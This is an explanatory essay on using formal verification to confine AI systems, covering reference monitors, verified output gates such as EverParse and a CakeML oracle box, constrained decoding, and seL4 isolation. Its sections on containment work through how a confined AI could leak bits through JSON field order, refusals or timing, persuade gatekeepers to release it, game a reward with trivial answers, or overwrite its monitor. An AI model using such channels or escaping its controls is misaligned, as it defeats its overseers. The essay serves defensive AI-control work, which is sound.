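# Formal verification as a limit on what AI-written and AI-operated software can output or change

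## What does it mean to prove that a program cannot do something?

Formal verification uses machine-checked mathematics to establish how a program behaves. Engineers write a specification, a formula that states which behaviours they allow. They then write a proof that every possible run of a mathematical model of the program meets the specification, and a small separate program, the proof checker, accepts or rejects the proof. People have done this for an operating-system kernel, compilers and a simple processor.

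AI systems now write software and use it to edit files, send network requests and make payments. Nobody can yet inspect a large neural network and tell what it will do next. But the software between the network and the outside world consists of ordinary instructions with exact meanings, so a proof about those instructions could limit what the AI outputs or changes, whatever the network computes. Most of the ideas behind such a proof are about fifty years old and come from work on division routines and shared Air Force computers.

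### Testing and proof

People usually gain confidence in a program by running it on examples. Dijkstra (1970) argued in *Notes on Structured Programming* that such tests can reveal bugs but can never prove that there are none. His example was a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit integers. It accepted 2^54 different pairs of numbers, and at some tens of microseconds per multiplication, testing them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform almost none of these multiplications in its working life, but nobody could know in advance which ones, so its users needed all of them to be correct.

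This problem gets worse as programs grow. If each of N components is correct with probability p, Dijkstra put the chance that the whole program is correct at roughly p^N. For a thousand components that are each 99.9% likely to be correct, that chance is about 37%. His solution was to reason from the program's text instead of treating the program as a black box.

*How can we reason about software?* (Leroy, 2021) traces the idea of proving what a program does from a 1949 paper by Alan Turing, through Robert Floyd's 1967 work, to the version that lasted, a set of rules Hoare published in 1969 in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*. Hoare's example program divides x by y through repeated subtraction, leaving the quotient in q and the remainder in r. All the variables hold non-negative integers.

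```
r := x
q := 0
while y ≤ r do
    r := r − y
    q := q + 1
```

Hoare described what this program achieves using the notation `P {Q} R`, now known as a Hoare triple. It means that if the precondition P holds before program Q starts, then the postcondition R holds when Q finishes. Here the precondition is `true`, because the program requires nothing of x and y except that they are non-negative integers. The postcondition is `x = r + y × q and r < y`.

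The difficulty is the loop, which may turn three times or three billion times depending on the input. The trick is to find an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. For this program `x = r + y × q` will do, and checking it takes a few lines:

- Before the loop, r equals x and q equals 0, so r + y × q = x + 0 = x.
- Now suppose the invariant holds and the loop turns once more, which it does only if y ≤ r. The new r is r − y and the new q is q + 1. Then (r − y) + y × (q + 1) = r − y + y × q + y = r + y × q, which was x already. The test y ≤ r earns its place here, because without it r − y could fall below zero, and this arithmetic has no negative numbers.
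- The loop stops only when y ≤ r is false, so at that point r < y. Add the invariant and the postcondition is complete.

With x = 17 and y = 5, the pair (r, q) takes the values (17, 0), (12, 1), (7, 2) and (2, 3), and r + 5 × q is always 17. A test would check only this case, while the argument above covers every x and y by induction on the number of loop iterations.

Hoare's fully formal version takes twelve lines, each justified by an axiom, a lemma, or a rule applied to earlier lines. The rule for loops, for example, permits the step from `P and B {S} P` to `P {while B do S} (not B) and P`, which is the argument about the invariant in general form. The formal proof is, as Hoare said, "excessively tedious", but a short program can check it, because whether a line fits a rule depends only on the pattern of its symbols. Checking the proof takes no ingenuity, even if finding the invariant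 did, so we don't need to trust the proof's source, which could be a professor, a brute-force search or an AI.

These rules covered very little of real programming. Hoare listed arrays, files, input and output, and parallel execution among the things he had left out, and he expected serious difficulty with pointers. He and others soon extended the rules to a larger class of programs, as Apt and Olderog describe in their history of Hoare's logic.

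### Bad things that never happen

If y is 0, the division program runs forever, because the test 0 ≤ r always passes and subtracting 0 leaves r unchanged. The theorem is still true, because Hoare stated explicitly that his triples hold only "provided that the program successfully terminates", and a program that never terminates cannot return a wrong answer.

This is a defect for somebody who wants a quotient, but it matters much less to somebody who wants to keep a program from doing damage. Alpern and Schneider (1986), in *Recognizing Safety and Liveness*, distinguish safety properties, which require that some "bad thing" does not happen during execution, from liveness properties, which require that some good thing eventually happens. Tripakis (2019), in *Safety and Liveness*, defines safety precisely. If an infinite run violates a safety property, then some finite initial part of that run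 has already violated it, and no continuation can repair the violation. "The program never pays out more than 100 dollars without approval" is a safety property because any violation occurs at a specific moment. "The program eventually replies" is not a safety property, because a reply might still come however long the program has been silent.

Most limits on what an AI may do are safety properties, meaning that any violation occurs within a finite number of steps. This makes them practical to enforce, because a mechanism that checks each action before it takes effect can block the one that would complete a violation, without predicting what happens later. However, a program that does nothing satisfies every requirement of the form "never emits X", so a proof of safety alone does not show that the system is useful.

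### The two gaps

A proof connects two mathematical objects, neither of which is what people ultimately care about. Kumar (2019), in *Verification / Security / Containment*, a talk at a workshop on beneficial AI, described four levels, from top to bottom: what we want the system to do, the formal specification, the formal model of the implementation, and what the real system does. The machine-checked proof connects the specification to the model. It does not cover the specification gap, between what we want and the specification, or the modelling gap, between the model and the real system.

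The division program already has a specification gap, because its postcondition can be satisfied without dividing anything. If someone forgets to write `r < y`, the assignments r := x and q := 0 satisfy what is left. Even the full postcondition is, as Hoare noted, a necessary condition for correctness but not a sufficient one. The assignments x := 0, y := 1, r := 0, q := 0 satisfy it for every input, because they overwrite x and y with values that make it true (0 = 0 + 1 × 0 and 0 < 1). Making the postcondition refer to the original values of x and y fixes this. A human programmer would be unlikely to submit such a program, but an automated search for any program that passes the proof checker might well produce it.

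*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) describes the same problem for AI. A verification theorem has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". Even if the theorem is correct, the outcome can be bad because φ is false of the real world or because ψ was the wrong thing to require. The paper's example of a wrong ψ is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible, which keeps emptying its container onto the floor so that it can clean up the same dirt again. The paper adds that nobody can verify the specification, since "beneficial" and "desirable" have no formal definition to check it against. Careful reading, testing and argument can bring a specification closer to what people want, but these are the fallible methods that proof was supposed to replace.

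Hoare's paper contains a small example of the modelling gap. Computers can represent only finitely many integers, and machines differ in what they do when a sum grows too large: some stop, some return the largest number available, and some wrap round to zero. Hoare chose basic axioms that hold under all three conventions. A proof that also relies on one of the conventions does not hold on a machine that follows another. RowHammer, a technique for corrupting memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells, is a more serious case. In nearly any mathematical model of a program, a memory cell changes only when something writes to it. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) point out in *The AGI Containment Problem* that attackers have used RowHammer to corrupt memory from inside a JavaScript interpreter, whose rules give the program no way to access that memory.

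Engineers can shrink the modelling gap by proving more of the stack. The trusted computing base is everything unproven that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. Kumar reported a 2018 demonstration in which a verified compiler produced code for a verified processor. Proofs replaced trust in the human-written code, the compiler and assembler, the runtime, the linker and loader, and the processor design. Kumar listed what still had to be trusted as the tool that turns the circuit description into a physical configuration of the chip, the external memory, and the formal requirements. The proof checker also belongs on that list. The requirements must be trusted however much of the stack engineers verify.

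### Monitors and confinement

"No program reads a file it has no right to read" is a safety property of a whole computer, including programs that nobody has written yet, so it can't be proved one program at a time. The alternative is to force every program to read files through one mechanism and prove that the mechanism blocks unauthorized reads.

Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, set out this idea for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one machine. Earlier defences kept outsiders away from the computer. Anderson's panel worried about a malicious user who has legitimate access and can write and run any program he likes. Its proposal was a reference monitor, a mechanism that compares every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program with a list of what the user may do. The panel set three conditions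 for it:

- Nobody can tamper with it.
- The system always invokes it. If it is switched off for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus, and they too must be tamper-proof and small enough to analyse.
- It is small enough for analysis and tests whose completeness one can assure. Otherwise there is no way to know that it works correctly in all cases.

The panel then applied the conditions to a commercial system, the Honeywell 635 running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own region of memory, which made it a reference monitor of a sort. But programs had to call the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, so the monitor was not always invoked. If the operating system itself counted as the monitor, it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many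 to analyse. Nor was the system safe from tampering, since penetration teams had already broken in several times. None of the known teams had failed, but Anderson would have put little faith in a failure as evidence of security, for Dijkstra's reason: if a team fails to get in, the state of the system is still unknown.

An AI that runs commands on a computer is in the same position as Anderson's malicious user, even if it isn't malicious. His conditions still apply, though the requirement that nobody can tamper with the monitor is harder to meet when the AI also maintains the software. The monitor must also be small enough to check thoroughly, and proof is one way to check it. Russell and colleagues cited seL4, an operating-system kernel that its makers had already checked mathematically against a specification.

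A monitor of this kind controls who may access what, but it does not by itself control what a program does with data it has properly received. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagined a customer who runs someone else's program, called the service, on confidential data. The confinement problem is to constrain the service so that it can send information only to its caller. Otherwise the service might leak the data by writing a file for its owner to collect or by sending its owner a message. Less obviously, it might encode the data in the bill. It might also open and close a file in a set pattern while a program run by its owner tries to open the same file and reads one bit from each success or failure. Or it might alternate between heavy computing and heavy disk use, so that another program could detect the pattern as changes in the machine's speed. This last signal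 is noisy, but Lampson observed that a suitable code will get the data through unless the effect on speed is exactly zero.

He sorted these routes into storage, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels, which were never meant to carry information. Cutting the service off from every other program would close them but make most services impossible. Under his more practical rule, the caller determines everything the service puts into its legitimate and covert channels, and the operating system enforces this, if necessary by slowing the service down or generating pointless disk accesses. Where that hurts performance too much, one can settle for limiting how many bits leak. Steven Lipner replied in 1975. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, he concluded that closing storage and legitimate channels adds little overhead, but closing covert channels reduces performance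 unreasonably.

Two of Lampson's remarks are important for AI. He wrote that confinement is a constraint placed on a program when it runs, not a property of the program itself, so one can confine a program without understanding it. He also doubted that any rigorous method could find every channel in even a moderately complex system. A proof can close the channels that appear in its model, but if the model leaves out time, the proof does not cover timing leaks, which are then part of the modelling gap.

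An AI's answers may do harm even when they go through the legitimate channel. Kumar distinguished answers that break the systems receiving them from answers that trick the people reading them. Babcock and colleagues recall role-plays in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, played a confined AI and persuaded the human gatekeepers to release him, although they stood to lose money by doing so. Confinement in Lampson's sense would not have helped, because Yudkowsky used only the channel they had agreed to keep open.

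### What one can verify around an AI

When an AI is part of a system, one might try to prove three different things, and people often conflate them.

Engineers can verify the software around the AI. For example, a gate can read whatever the network produces and forward only messages of an approved form. Engineers prove once, before the AI runs, that for every string s, the gate's output on s lies in the permitted set. Because the theorem covers every s, it requires no assumptions about the network and holds whether s comes from a good model, a broken one or a random number generator.

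A program written by an AI can be verified like any other, because a program is a finite text in a language with exact rules, and the proof does not depend on who wrote the program. If an AI had written Hoare's division routine, the invariant and the twelve-line proof would be the same. If the AI also supplies the proof, the recipient can run a proof checker and does not have to trust the AI. This is the idea of proof-carrying code, which arrives with a safety proof that the recipient checks before running the code.

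One can also verify each action when the AI proposes it. The relevant actions are boundary events, which are effects that leave the controlled system, such as a payment or a network request. A monitor checks the proposed action against a policy, or requires a proof that the action complies, and blocks it otherwise. The proof covers a single step and its consequences in the formal model, not how the network chose that step.

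None of these requires a theorem about the neural network, because each assumes the network may produce any output. This very pessimistic assumption limits the guarantee to effects that the surrounding software can recognise and block. If a permitted message is harmful because of what it means to its reader, the gate will still forward it.

Quinn Dougherty, who promotes formal methods for AI security, regards proving the network itself safe as a non-starter. His main reason is a 2024 attempt by Gross and colleagues to find short proofs about small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. The computation their proofs required grew almost as the cube of the model's width, even for a toy problem, and he concludes that proofs about state-of-the-art models would require too much.

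### How the idea reached AI safety

Russell and colleagues were more hopeful about this in a 2015 research agenda published in *AI Magazine*. They suggested that engineers might verify the designs of AI systems as well as the software beneath them, particularly when a system consists of separate modules whose guarantees can be combined. That method is of little use for a large language model, because most of the model is one learned component. They also distinguished verification ("Did I build the system right?") from validity ("Did I build the right system?"). The gap between the two is the specification gap. In a separate passage on security, they called for "containers" for AI systems that might behave badly in less controlled environments.

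A 2016 paper by Babcock and colleagues examined how to contain artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human ability across most tasks, while researchers test a system whose behavior they cannot yet predict. A capable system might tamper with a test or break out of it, so the tests needed to find out whether testing is safe may themselves be unsafe. The paper lists what a container should guarantee: no unintended inputs or outputs, log files the AI cannot alter, tripwires it cannot remove, reproducible runs, a clean reset of the hardware afterwards, and no leakage between experiments. No software available at the time met all of these requirements, several of which are Anderson's and Lampson's with the AI as the untrusted program.

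In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) searched a public database of security flaws for the main virtualisation and sandboxing products, the standard tools for running untrusted code. Every major product they looked at had had critical vulnerabilities within the previous two years. They doubted that any would ever hold against an intelligence beyond the human level, and they described containment as a tool for testing and developing AI whose safety would eventually have to rest on something else. They proposed stacking several dissimilar tools and adding intrusion detection so that one flaw would not defeat the containment, an approach that hardly used proof.

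In a 2019 talk, Kumar proposed putting an AI with restricted inputs and outputs inside a secure box and verifying the box. He had a small working example that ran as verified machine code. He concluded that people can verify complex systems down to the hardware if the systems are well specified, but that this remains very far from how they normally develop software.

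## How can a program be proved to emit only outputs of a fixed form?

A gate between an AI and the outside world needs an exact definition of the messages it may release, and code that can only output messages that fit it. The definition can be a grammar, which is a set of rules for building acceptable strings. For example, the grammar "some digits, a space, some more digits" accepts `3 5` and rejects `3 five`. The definition can also be a predicate, a yes-or-no test that a program can always finish. A predicate can relate parts of a message, for example by requiring that the second number be at least as large as the first.

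### Parse, then print again

The obvious gate checks the AI's string and forwards it if it passes, but a bug in the checker can let malformed strings through. Even a perfect checker forwards details that don't affect the meaning, such as the order of the fields in JSON, a common text format for structured data. An AI that fills in ten fields can therefore choose among 10! = 3,628,800 orders, which is enough to pass almost 22 bits to an accomplice without changing any field's contents.

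A safer gate throws the original string away. A parser turns the string into a value in memory, such as a pair of integers, and a printer then writes that value out afresh in one canonical way:

```
gate(s) = print(v)            if parse(s) succeeds with value v
gate(s) = "error"             if parse(s) fails
```

Most of the proof concerns the printer. If print(v) fits the format for every value v of the right type, then for every string s, gate(s) is either in the format or the error message. The parser doesn't have to be correct for this to hold. If it misreads `35` as 53, the gate prints the wrong number, but still a number. The parser does have to be memory-safe, because otherwise a malicious string could make it overwrite the printer's code or data, and the proof would no longer apply to what the gate prints.

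Attacks of this kind often target parsers. In *EverParse*, a 2025 talk to internet engineers, Ramananandro cited a figure from DARPA and MITRE, two American research bodies, that 80% of software security vulnerabilities come from failures of parsing and input validation. He said that most of the faulty code is handwritten.

### EverParse

EverParse, a tool from Microsoft Research, generates parsers and proofs about them. An engineer describes a message format in a small language called 3D, which looks like data declarations in the C programming language with conditions added. For example, the "urgent pointer" field in a message of the internet protocol TCP may be nonzero only when a flag called URG is on, so the 3D description includes the condition `UrgentPointer == 0 || URG == 1`. Other conditions tie the length of one field to the value of another. EverParse translates the description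 into F*, a language for writing programs and proofs together, proves the parser correct automatically, and generates C code from it.

The parser never reads outside its buffer or overflows an integer. It accepts every valid message and rejects every ill-formed one. The version for shared memory also reads each byte at most once. If it read a byte twice, a malicious sender could supply a harmless value for the check and replace it before the program uses it. An AI that writes its answers into memory it shares with the gate could do the same.

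EverParse also generates serialisers, the equivalent of the printer for binary data. Microsoft Research's *EverParse*, a 2021 post, gives two equations that connect them to the parsers:

- parse(serialize(m)) = m for every message m.
- serialize(parse(b)) = b for every valid byte string b.

The first equation implies that writing out a message and reading it back returns the same message. The second implies that each message has only one valid encoding, since two valid byte strings that parse to the same m must both equal serialize(m). This closes the leak through field order, because serializing a parsed message again produces the same bytes as forwarding the original. A gate for AI output could use such a format today. Project Everest's *Verified efficient parsing for binary data formats* describes a verified library for the deterministic encoding of CBOR, a binary format related to JSON,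 though the library doesn't support floating-point numbers.

The largest deployment Ramananandro described is in Hyper-V, Microsoft's software for running several virtual machines on one computer. Code from EverParse validates every network packet that passes through Hyper-V in Windows 10, Windows 11 and the Azure cloud. A rented virtual machine resembles an AI behind a gate because it may be running hostile software that can craft any packet. EverParse verifies the roughly 6,000 lines of 3D descriptions in 82 seconds and produces about 30,000 lines of C, which slow the system down by less than 2%. Writing the descriptions took about one person-year, according to Ramananandro, because engineers had to work out the actual formats from documents and old code.

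A Microsoft project called 3DGen gives this job to AI agents, which read a protocol's documentation and propose a 3D description. Other tools then generate test packets and compare the new parser with an existing one. EverParse generates only memory-safe parsers, so the C code is memory-safe whatever the agents write. You can limit AI-written software easily in this way, by letting the AI write only in a language whose programs all have the property you want. Ramananandro warned that people still have to review the description, since a memory-safe parser may still parse the wrong format.

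EverParse's proofs apply to F* code, which is then translated to C and compiled. The translator and the C compiler are therefore both part of the trusted computing base.

### Kumar's oracle box

Kumar applied the parse-and-print design to an AI and extended the proof down to machine code. His example AI is an oracle, a system that may only answer questions. Its task is to factorise semiprimes, which are products of two primes. Given n, it should return p and q such that p × q = n.

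The box also controls the AI's reward, using a rule from Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017). *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* assumes the worst case, an oracle that maximises its reward, knows an answer that would get its readers to release it, and would get the maximum reward by escaping. The remedy is to reward the oracle only for answers that nobody reads, so that it gains no reward by manipulating readers. Occasionally, at random, an "erasure event" occurs, in which the system hides the answer from people, scores it automatically and gives the oracle that score as its reward. On all other runs, the oracle gets zero reward and shuts down before people see the answer.

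The oracle therefore predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer. Reading the answer may change stock prices, but not the factors of 15. A harder problem is that the argument assumes the AI maximises this reward, which is a claim about the network that no proof about the box can establish.

Kumar's slide gives the box's specification as a function of the query, the AI's answer and a random byte c. In plain notation:

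```
no random byte:                     print an error; reward 0
answer is not a pair of numbers:    print an error; reward 0
query is not a number:              print an error; reward 0

otherwise, for query n and answer (p, q):
    if c < 128:    print p and q; reward 0
    if c ≥ 128:    print "(answer erased)"; reward 1 if p × q = n, else 0
```

A byte has 256 possible values, so if c is uniformly random, the box prints the answer half the time and erases it otherwise. The slide mistakenly puts the comment marking the erasure event on the branch that prints. This does no harm at even odds, but if someone trusted the comment and changed 128 to 26 to erase one answer in ten, the box would erase about nine in ten. The proof would still pass, because a proof checker ignores comments.

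### From the specification to the processor

Kumar put this function through the tools of CakeML, a programming language whose compiler has a machine-checked proof of correctness. Lööw, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Verified Compilation on a Verified Processor*, explain the route, using a program that counts words:

1. The engineer writes the specification as functions in HOL, a theorem prover.
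2. A translator turns such functions into a CakeML program and produces a theorem that the program computes the same thing.
3. The compiler turns the program into machine code. Its developers proved once, for all programs, that the machine code can do only what the source program can do, with one exception described below.
4. The engineer runs the compiler inside the theorem prover, which yields the exact bytes of machine code and a theorem that the compiler produces those bytes for this program.
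5. Chaining these theorems gives one theorem that connects the bytes to the original specification.

For the box, the chain ended in a theorem about code for x86, the instruction set of most PCs and servers.

The exception is running out of memory, when the program may stop after printing only the beginning of its output. In Kumar's box, an answer of `35 12` could come out as `35 1`, which looks like a valid answer. The theorem therefore guarantees that the output is a permitted message or the beginning of one. The output is complete whenever the program exits with the success code, so the recipient can avoid acting on a partial message by holding the output until that code arrives.

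The x86 theorem also assumes that the operating system loads the program correctly and that its system calls behave as modelled. Lööw and colleagues proved much of this instead of assuming it, by compiling for Silver, the verified processor from the 2018 demonstration that Kumar reported. They proved that the processor's design, written in the circuit-description language Verilog, implements its instruction set, and they verified the code for the system calls. They then proved that if the word-counting program and an input of up to about 5 MB are in memory, the circuit eventually halts, and if it reports success, it has output the right count. They proved the same kind of theorem for the CakeML compiler itself. Kumar presented the box and the processor as separate results, so the box's theorem extends only to x86 machine code.

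| What remained trusted | Program on x86 | Program on Silver |
|---|---|---|
| Loading and system calls | The operating system and its tools | Only that code and input are correctly in memory |
| Processor | The model of x86, and the chip's conformity to it | The model of Verilog, the tools that turn Verilog into a chip configuration, and the chip |
| Input and output | The operating system | The memory module, some connecting circuitry, and a Python script on a second processor running Linux |
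| Both | The proof checker and the specification | The proof checker and the specification |

The Python script is a problem for anyone who wants to limit output, because it handled Silver's requests to print text, and neither the script nor the operating system it ran on was verified. Lööw and colleagues chose this setup for convenience and suggested that simple displays could replace it.

Their work also revealed a flaw in the earlier theorems. When they tried to prove the compiler's assumptions about its environment, they found contradictory assumptions about how pointers line up in memory. A theorem with contradictory assumptions is true but useless, because no machine can satisfy them. The contradiction had gone unnoticed in CakeML's main theorem. It didn't depend on the type of processor, so it could have affected the theorem about Kumar's box too. It was easy to fix once they had found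 it.

Unexpectedly, the first programs run on Silver stopped at once because the memory layout and startup code were slightly wrong. The proof did not rule this out, since the theorem allowed a program to stop with an out-of-memory error at any time, even before it had done anything.

Compiling a one-line program takes about four hours on Silver, compared with two or three seconds on a modern Intel processor. But the software half of the method has been extended to other languages. *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (2025) reuses the lower parts of the CakeML compiler, which targets six architectures, for a language suited to drivers. *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny* (2025) uses CakeML to build a verified compiler for Dafny, a language with built-in support for specifications.

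A verified binary can still receive its input from an unverified parser. *Dandelion* (2022), which checks approximations of mathematical functions, uses CakeML to produce verified machine code for its slowest computations, but the parser that feeds data into that code is unverified. Kumar's specification refers to its parser by name, so his theorem covers parsing as well.

### How much can a well-formed answer carry?

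If all of these proofs are right and the box behaves exactly as specified, an AI that can choose among N distinguishable outputs can send out at most log₂ N bits in one run, however clever it is. Kumar's slides don't include this calculation, but it follows from his function.

The box prints answers without checking them, so it accepts any two numbers, and the function sets no limit on their size. Two 64-bit numbers can hold 128 bits, the length of a common type of encryption key. An AI that had found such a key could print it as two numbers and still satisfy the specification. Erasure would prevent this on half the runs, but the whole key would still be printed on the rest.

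The obvious fix is to print the answer only if p × q = n. For n = 15, four answers pass this test, (1, 15), (3, 5), (5, 3) and (15, 1), so the AI can still convey 2 bits by choosing between them. Also requiring 1 < p ≤ q leaves only (3, 5), so the AI can no longer choose between answers. This works because n is the product of two primes. For n = 60, the same test leaves five answers, from 2 × 30 to 6 × 10, which can convey a little over 2 bits.

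The extra condition also corrects the reward. In the slide's version, the trivial answer 1 × n earns the full reward whenever erasure occurs, because its product is n. An AI that maximised its reward perfectly would therefore have no reason to factorise anything. Hoare's division program has the same kind of specification gap, and the gap remains even if the proof extends down to machine code.

The repaired box still leaks a little information. The AI can refuse to answer, or send something that doesn't parse, and the choice between answering and refusing can convey up to one bit. Erasure does not hide this bit, because the box tests whether the answer parses before it tests c, and prints the error whatever the value of c. Testing c first, and printing the same message on every erased run, would hide it. The AI's response time also carries information.

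Even a one-bit leak adds up over many runs. Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, restricts the AI to a short list of answers that people believe to be safe. They point out that two answers can be unsafe together even if each is safe alone. If messages of up to 5 bits are safe, asking two oracles for 5 bits each still produces a 10-bit message, one of 1,024 possible messages, which nobody has shown to be safe. They therefore want each answer scored and settled before the next question is asked. A thousand runs of the repaired box could leak up to 1,000 bits through refusals alone, so the specification should limit the number of runs. Kumar listed "run only once" among the possible extras.

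Factorisation is close to an ideal case because it is hard to do, easy to check, and has one right answer. For a request such as "write a report on this company", no short predicate picks out the right answer, and a format loose enough to permit a useful report leaves room for thousands of bits. A well-formed report can also do harm through what it says, and for this reason *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) puts truthfulness and deception outside the scope of its proofs.

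### Constraining the model as it writes

Another approach prevents the model from producing malformed text. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a separate program, the decoder, picks one. In grammar-constrained decoding, the decoder first masks every token that would break the grammar, setting its probability to zero, and then picks from the rest.

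Suppose the format is a date such as `2024-10-15`. The partial text `2024-10` is not a date, but the decoder must allow it because it can be continued into one. The decoder should allow a token only if the resulting text can still be completed to a text in the grammar, and allow the end marker only if the text is already in the grammar. By induction on the number of tokens, every partial text can then be completed, and every text that finishes with the end marker is in the grammar.

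The guarantee fails if the text stops for another reason. Operators usually cap the number of tokens, and a model that reaches the cap leaves only the beginning of a grammatical string. The cut is obvious in a date such as `2024-10`, but `pay 100` can be cut to `pay 10`, which is a valid instruction to pay a different amount. CakeML's out-of-memory exit creates the same problem, and the solution is similar: the format can require a closing mark, and the recipient can reject any message without one.

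Masking also checks only whether a valid ending exists, not how likely the model is to reach it, so it can push the model into text it would rarely have written. *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* (2026) addresses this by multiplying each token's probability by the estimated chance that the finished text will meet the constraint. The estimate comes from a simpler statistical model. The paper proves properties of this algorithm.

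Proving a constrained decoding algorithm correct does not prove that the code implementing it is correct. The decoder has to compute its mask over a vocabulary that may exceed 100,000 tokens, whose boundaries may not line up with the symbols of the grammar. It also runs inside the large body of software that runs the model. Unless that software has been verified, all of it is part of the trusted computing base for the decoder's guarantee. A small verified gate placed after the decoder avoids this by blocking any malformed outputs. The mask is then used to make well-formed outputs likely, so fewer runs are wasted.

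### How often would the model break the format by itself?

Sampling can estimate how likely a model without a mask is to obey the format. *BEAVER* (Suresh, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) computes bounds that are certain to contain the true probability. The 2025 version requires the constraint to be prefix-closed, which means that once an output violates it, no further text can repair the violation. This is the counterpart for text of a safety property. "Never contains the command `rm`" and "could still become a date" are prefix-closed, but "is a date" is not, because a partial date can still be completed.

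BEAVER builds a tree of partial texts that have not yet violated the constraint. At each step it takes the most probable unfinished text, runs the model once to get the probabilities of all next tokens, and adds only the continuations that obey the constraint. This also excludes every text that begins with a violating continuation. At every stage, the total probability of the finished texts in the tree is a lower bound on the probability that the model obeys the constraint. Adding the probability of the unfinished texts gives an upper bound, because it assumes that all of them will obey it.

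The paper illustrates this with an invented model that has a vocabulary of 16 tokens and writes short shell commands. The constraint forbids deleting files, changing permissions and accessing the password file. Drawing ten complete samples takes 34 runs of the model and yields only four different commands, which puts the probability of compliance between 0.448 and 0.93. BEAVER narrows this to between 0.7 and 0.8 after ten runs, so the model breaks the rule between 20% and 30% of the time.

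Suresh and colleagues then tested real models on mathematical problems, leaks of email addresses and the security of generated code. With the same amount of computation, BEAVER's bounds were 6 to 8 times tighter than those from sampling, and it identified 3 to 4 times as many high-risk cases.

These bounds apply to one prompt at a time and to the model's raw probabilities. Changing the sampling settings or a word of the prompt changes the bounds, and an attacker may be free to change the prompt. If a model breaks the format once in a million responses to some prompt, ten million responses will contain about ten violations. A verified gate releases none of them, whatever the rate. For someone who runs such a gate, BEAVER's bounds are more useful as an estimate of how often it will reject the model's responses.

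## How can code be proved unable to alter the monitor that checks it?

A verified gate is guaranteed to block every malformed output only while it remains unchanged. An AI that edits files and runs commands might overwrite the gate's program, loosen its grammar or delete its log. Engineers therefore also need to prove that nothing behind the gate can alter it, a property that security engineers call integrity.

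### The theorem and its invariant

Call the untrusted code U, and let M be the memory that holds the monitor's code, policy and data. The theorem to prove is:

```
for every program U, and every sequence of steps
by which U takes the system from its starting state s0 to a state s:
    contents of M in s = contents of M in s0
```

The theorem covers only U's steps, because the monitor has to write to its own log. U also needs a way to submit requests, so suppose it can leave them in a mailbox outside M.

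Nobody can prove this by reading U, which could be any program at all. The proof looks instead at the operations the system offers to U, and shows that each one preserves an invariant. "M has not changed" is too weak to serve as the invariant. U might make a request that changes nothing in M but gives U permission to write there, and U's next step could then erase the monitor. The invariant has to cover permissions as well:

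- M has the same contents as in s0.
- U has no permission to write to M, or to change who may write to M.
- The system does not list any part of M as free memory.

Each operation then needs a clause that lists everything it may modify. For a toy system with four operations, the clauses could look like this:

| What U does | What this may modify | Why the invariant survives |
|---|---|---|
| Writes to an address | That address, if U has permission to write there | U has no such permission in M |
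| Sends a request | The mailbox | The mailbox is outside M |
| Shares a permission with another untrusted program | The other program's permissions | U has no permission over M to share |
| Asks for more memory | A free block, and U's permissions over it | No part of M is free |

Since the invariant holds at the start and all four operations preserve it, it holds after any sequence of them. U therefore cannot change M, however many steps U takes, even if something much cleverer than the engineers chooses them. But the argument fails if the list leaves out an operation, such as a debugging command that can write anywhere.

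### Isolation by a verified kernel

The kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with full access to the hardware, so a bug in it could let any program alter the monitor. seL4 is a microkernel, meaning it handles only memory, threads, messages and access control, and leaves drivers and file systems to ordinary programs. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, puts it at 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, compared with tens of millions for a mainstream operating system. He writes that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so doubling the specification would take about four times the work.

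The central proof about seL4 is of functional correctness, which means that the kernel's C code behaves as specified. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, describe it as a chain of refinements. The chain runs from an abstract specification of what each system call does, through a more detailed specification and the C code, to the machine code. Each refinement proof shows that every step at the lower level matches a step that the level above permits. If the abstract specification is then proved to preserve an invariant across every system call, the theorem also holds for the C code. Around 80% of the properties in the design proof concern preserving invariants.

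In 2011 Sewell, Winwood and colleagues, in *seL4 Enforces Integrity*, used this to prove an integrity theorem for the real kernel. Access in seL4 depends on capabilities, tokens in protected memory that name an object and state what the holder may do with it. A running system can contain hundreds of thousands of them, so the theorem refers to a simpler policy. Engineers group objects into components and draw arrows to show which component may read from, write to or send messages to which. Brecknell (2022), in *Explaining the seL4 integrity theorems*, gives the result in plain terms. If a program calls the kernel in a state where the policy includes every permission that exists, two things follow:

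- **Integrity:** every change during the call is one that the policy allows the program's component to make.
- **Authority confinement:** after the call, the policy still includes every permission that exists.

Authority confinement serves the same purpose as the permissions clause in the toy invariant, because it lets you apply the integrity theorem again at the next kernel call. Eight rules define the acceptable changes to kernel objects. For example, a component may do anything to its own objects, and a thread waiting for a message may wake up with the message in its registers if the sender has permission to send there. Between kernel calls, the processor blocks forbidden writes by checking page tables. The theorems cover these tables too, because they are kernel objects.

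To protect a monitor, engineers could put it and the AI agent in separate components, let the agent only send messages to the monitor, and give only the monitor access to the network driver. No sequence of kernel calls by the agent could then change the monitor's code, policy or log. The agent could still wake the monitor with a message, and in some cases it could remove a waiting thread from its queue. That might stall the monitor, which would release nothing to the network while stalled.

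The theorems hold only if the policy does not give the agent full control over another component. If one component can send capabilities to another, the policy must treat each as having full control over the other, so the channel from agent to monitor must not carry capabilities.

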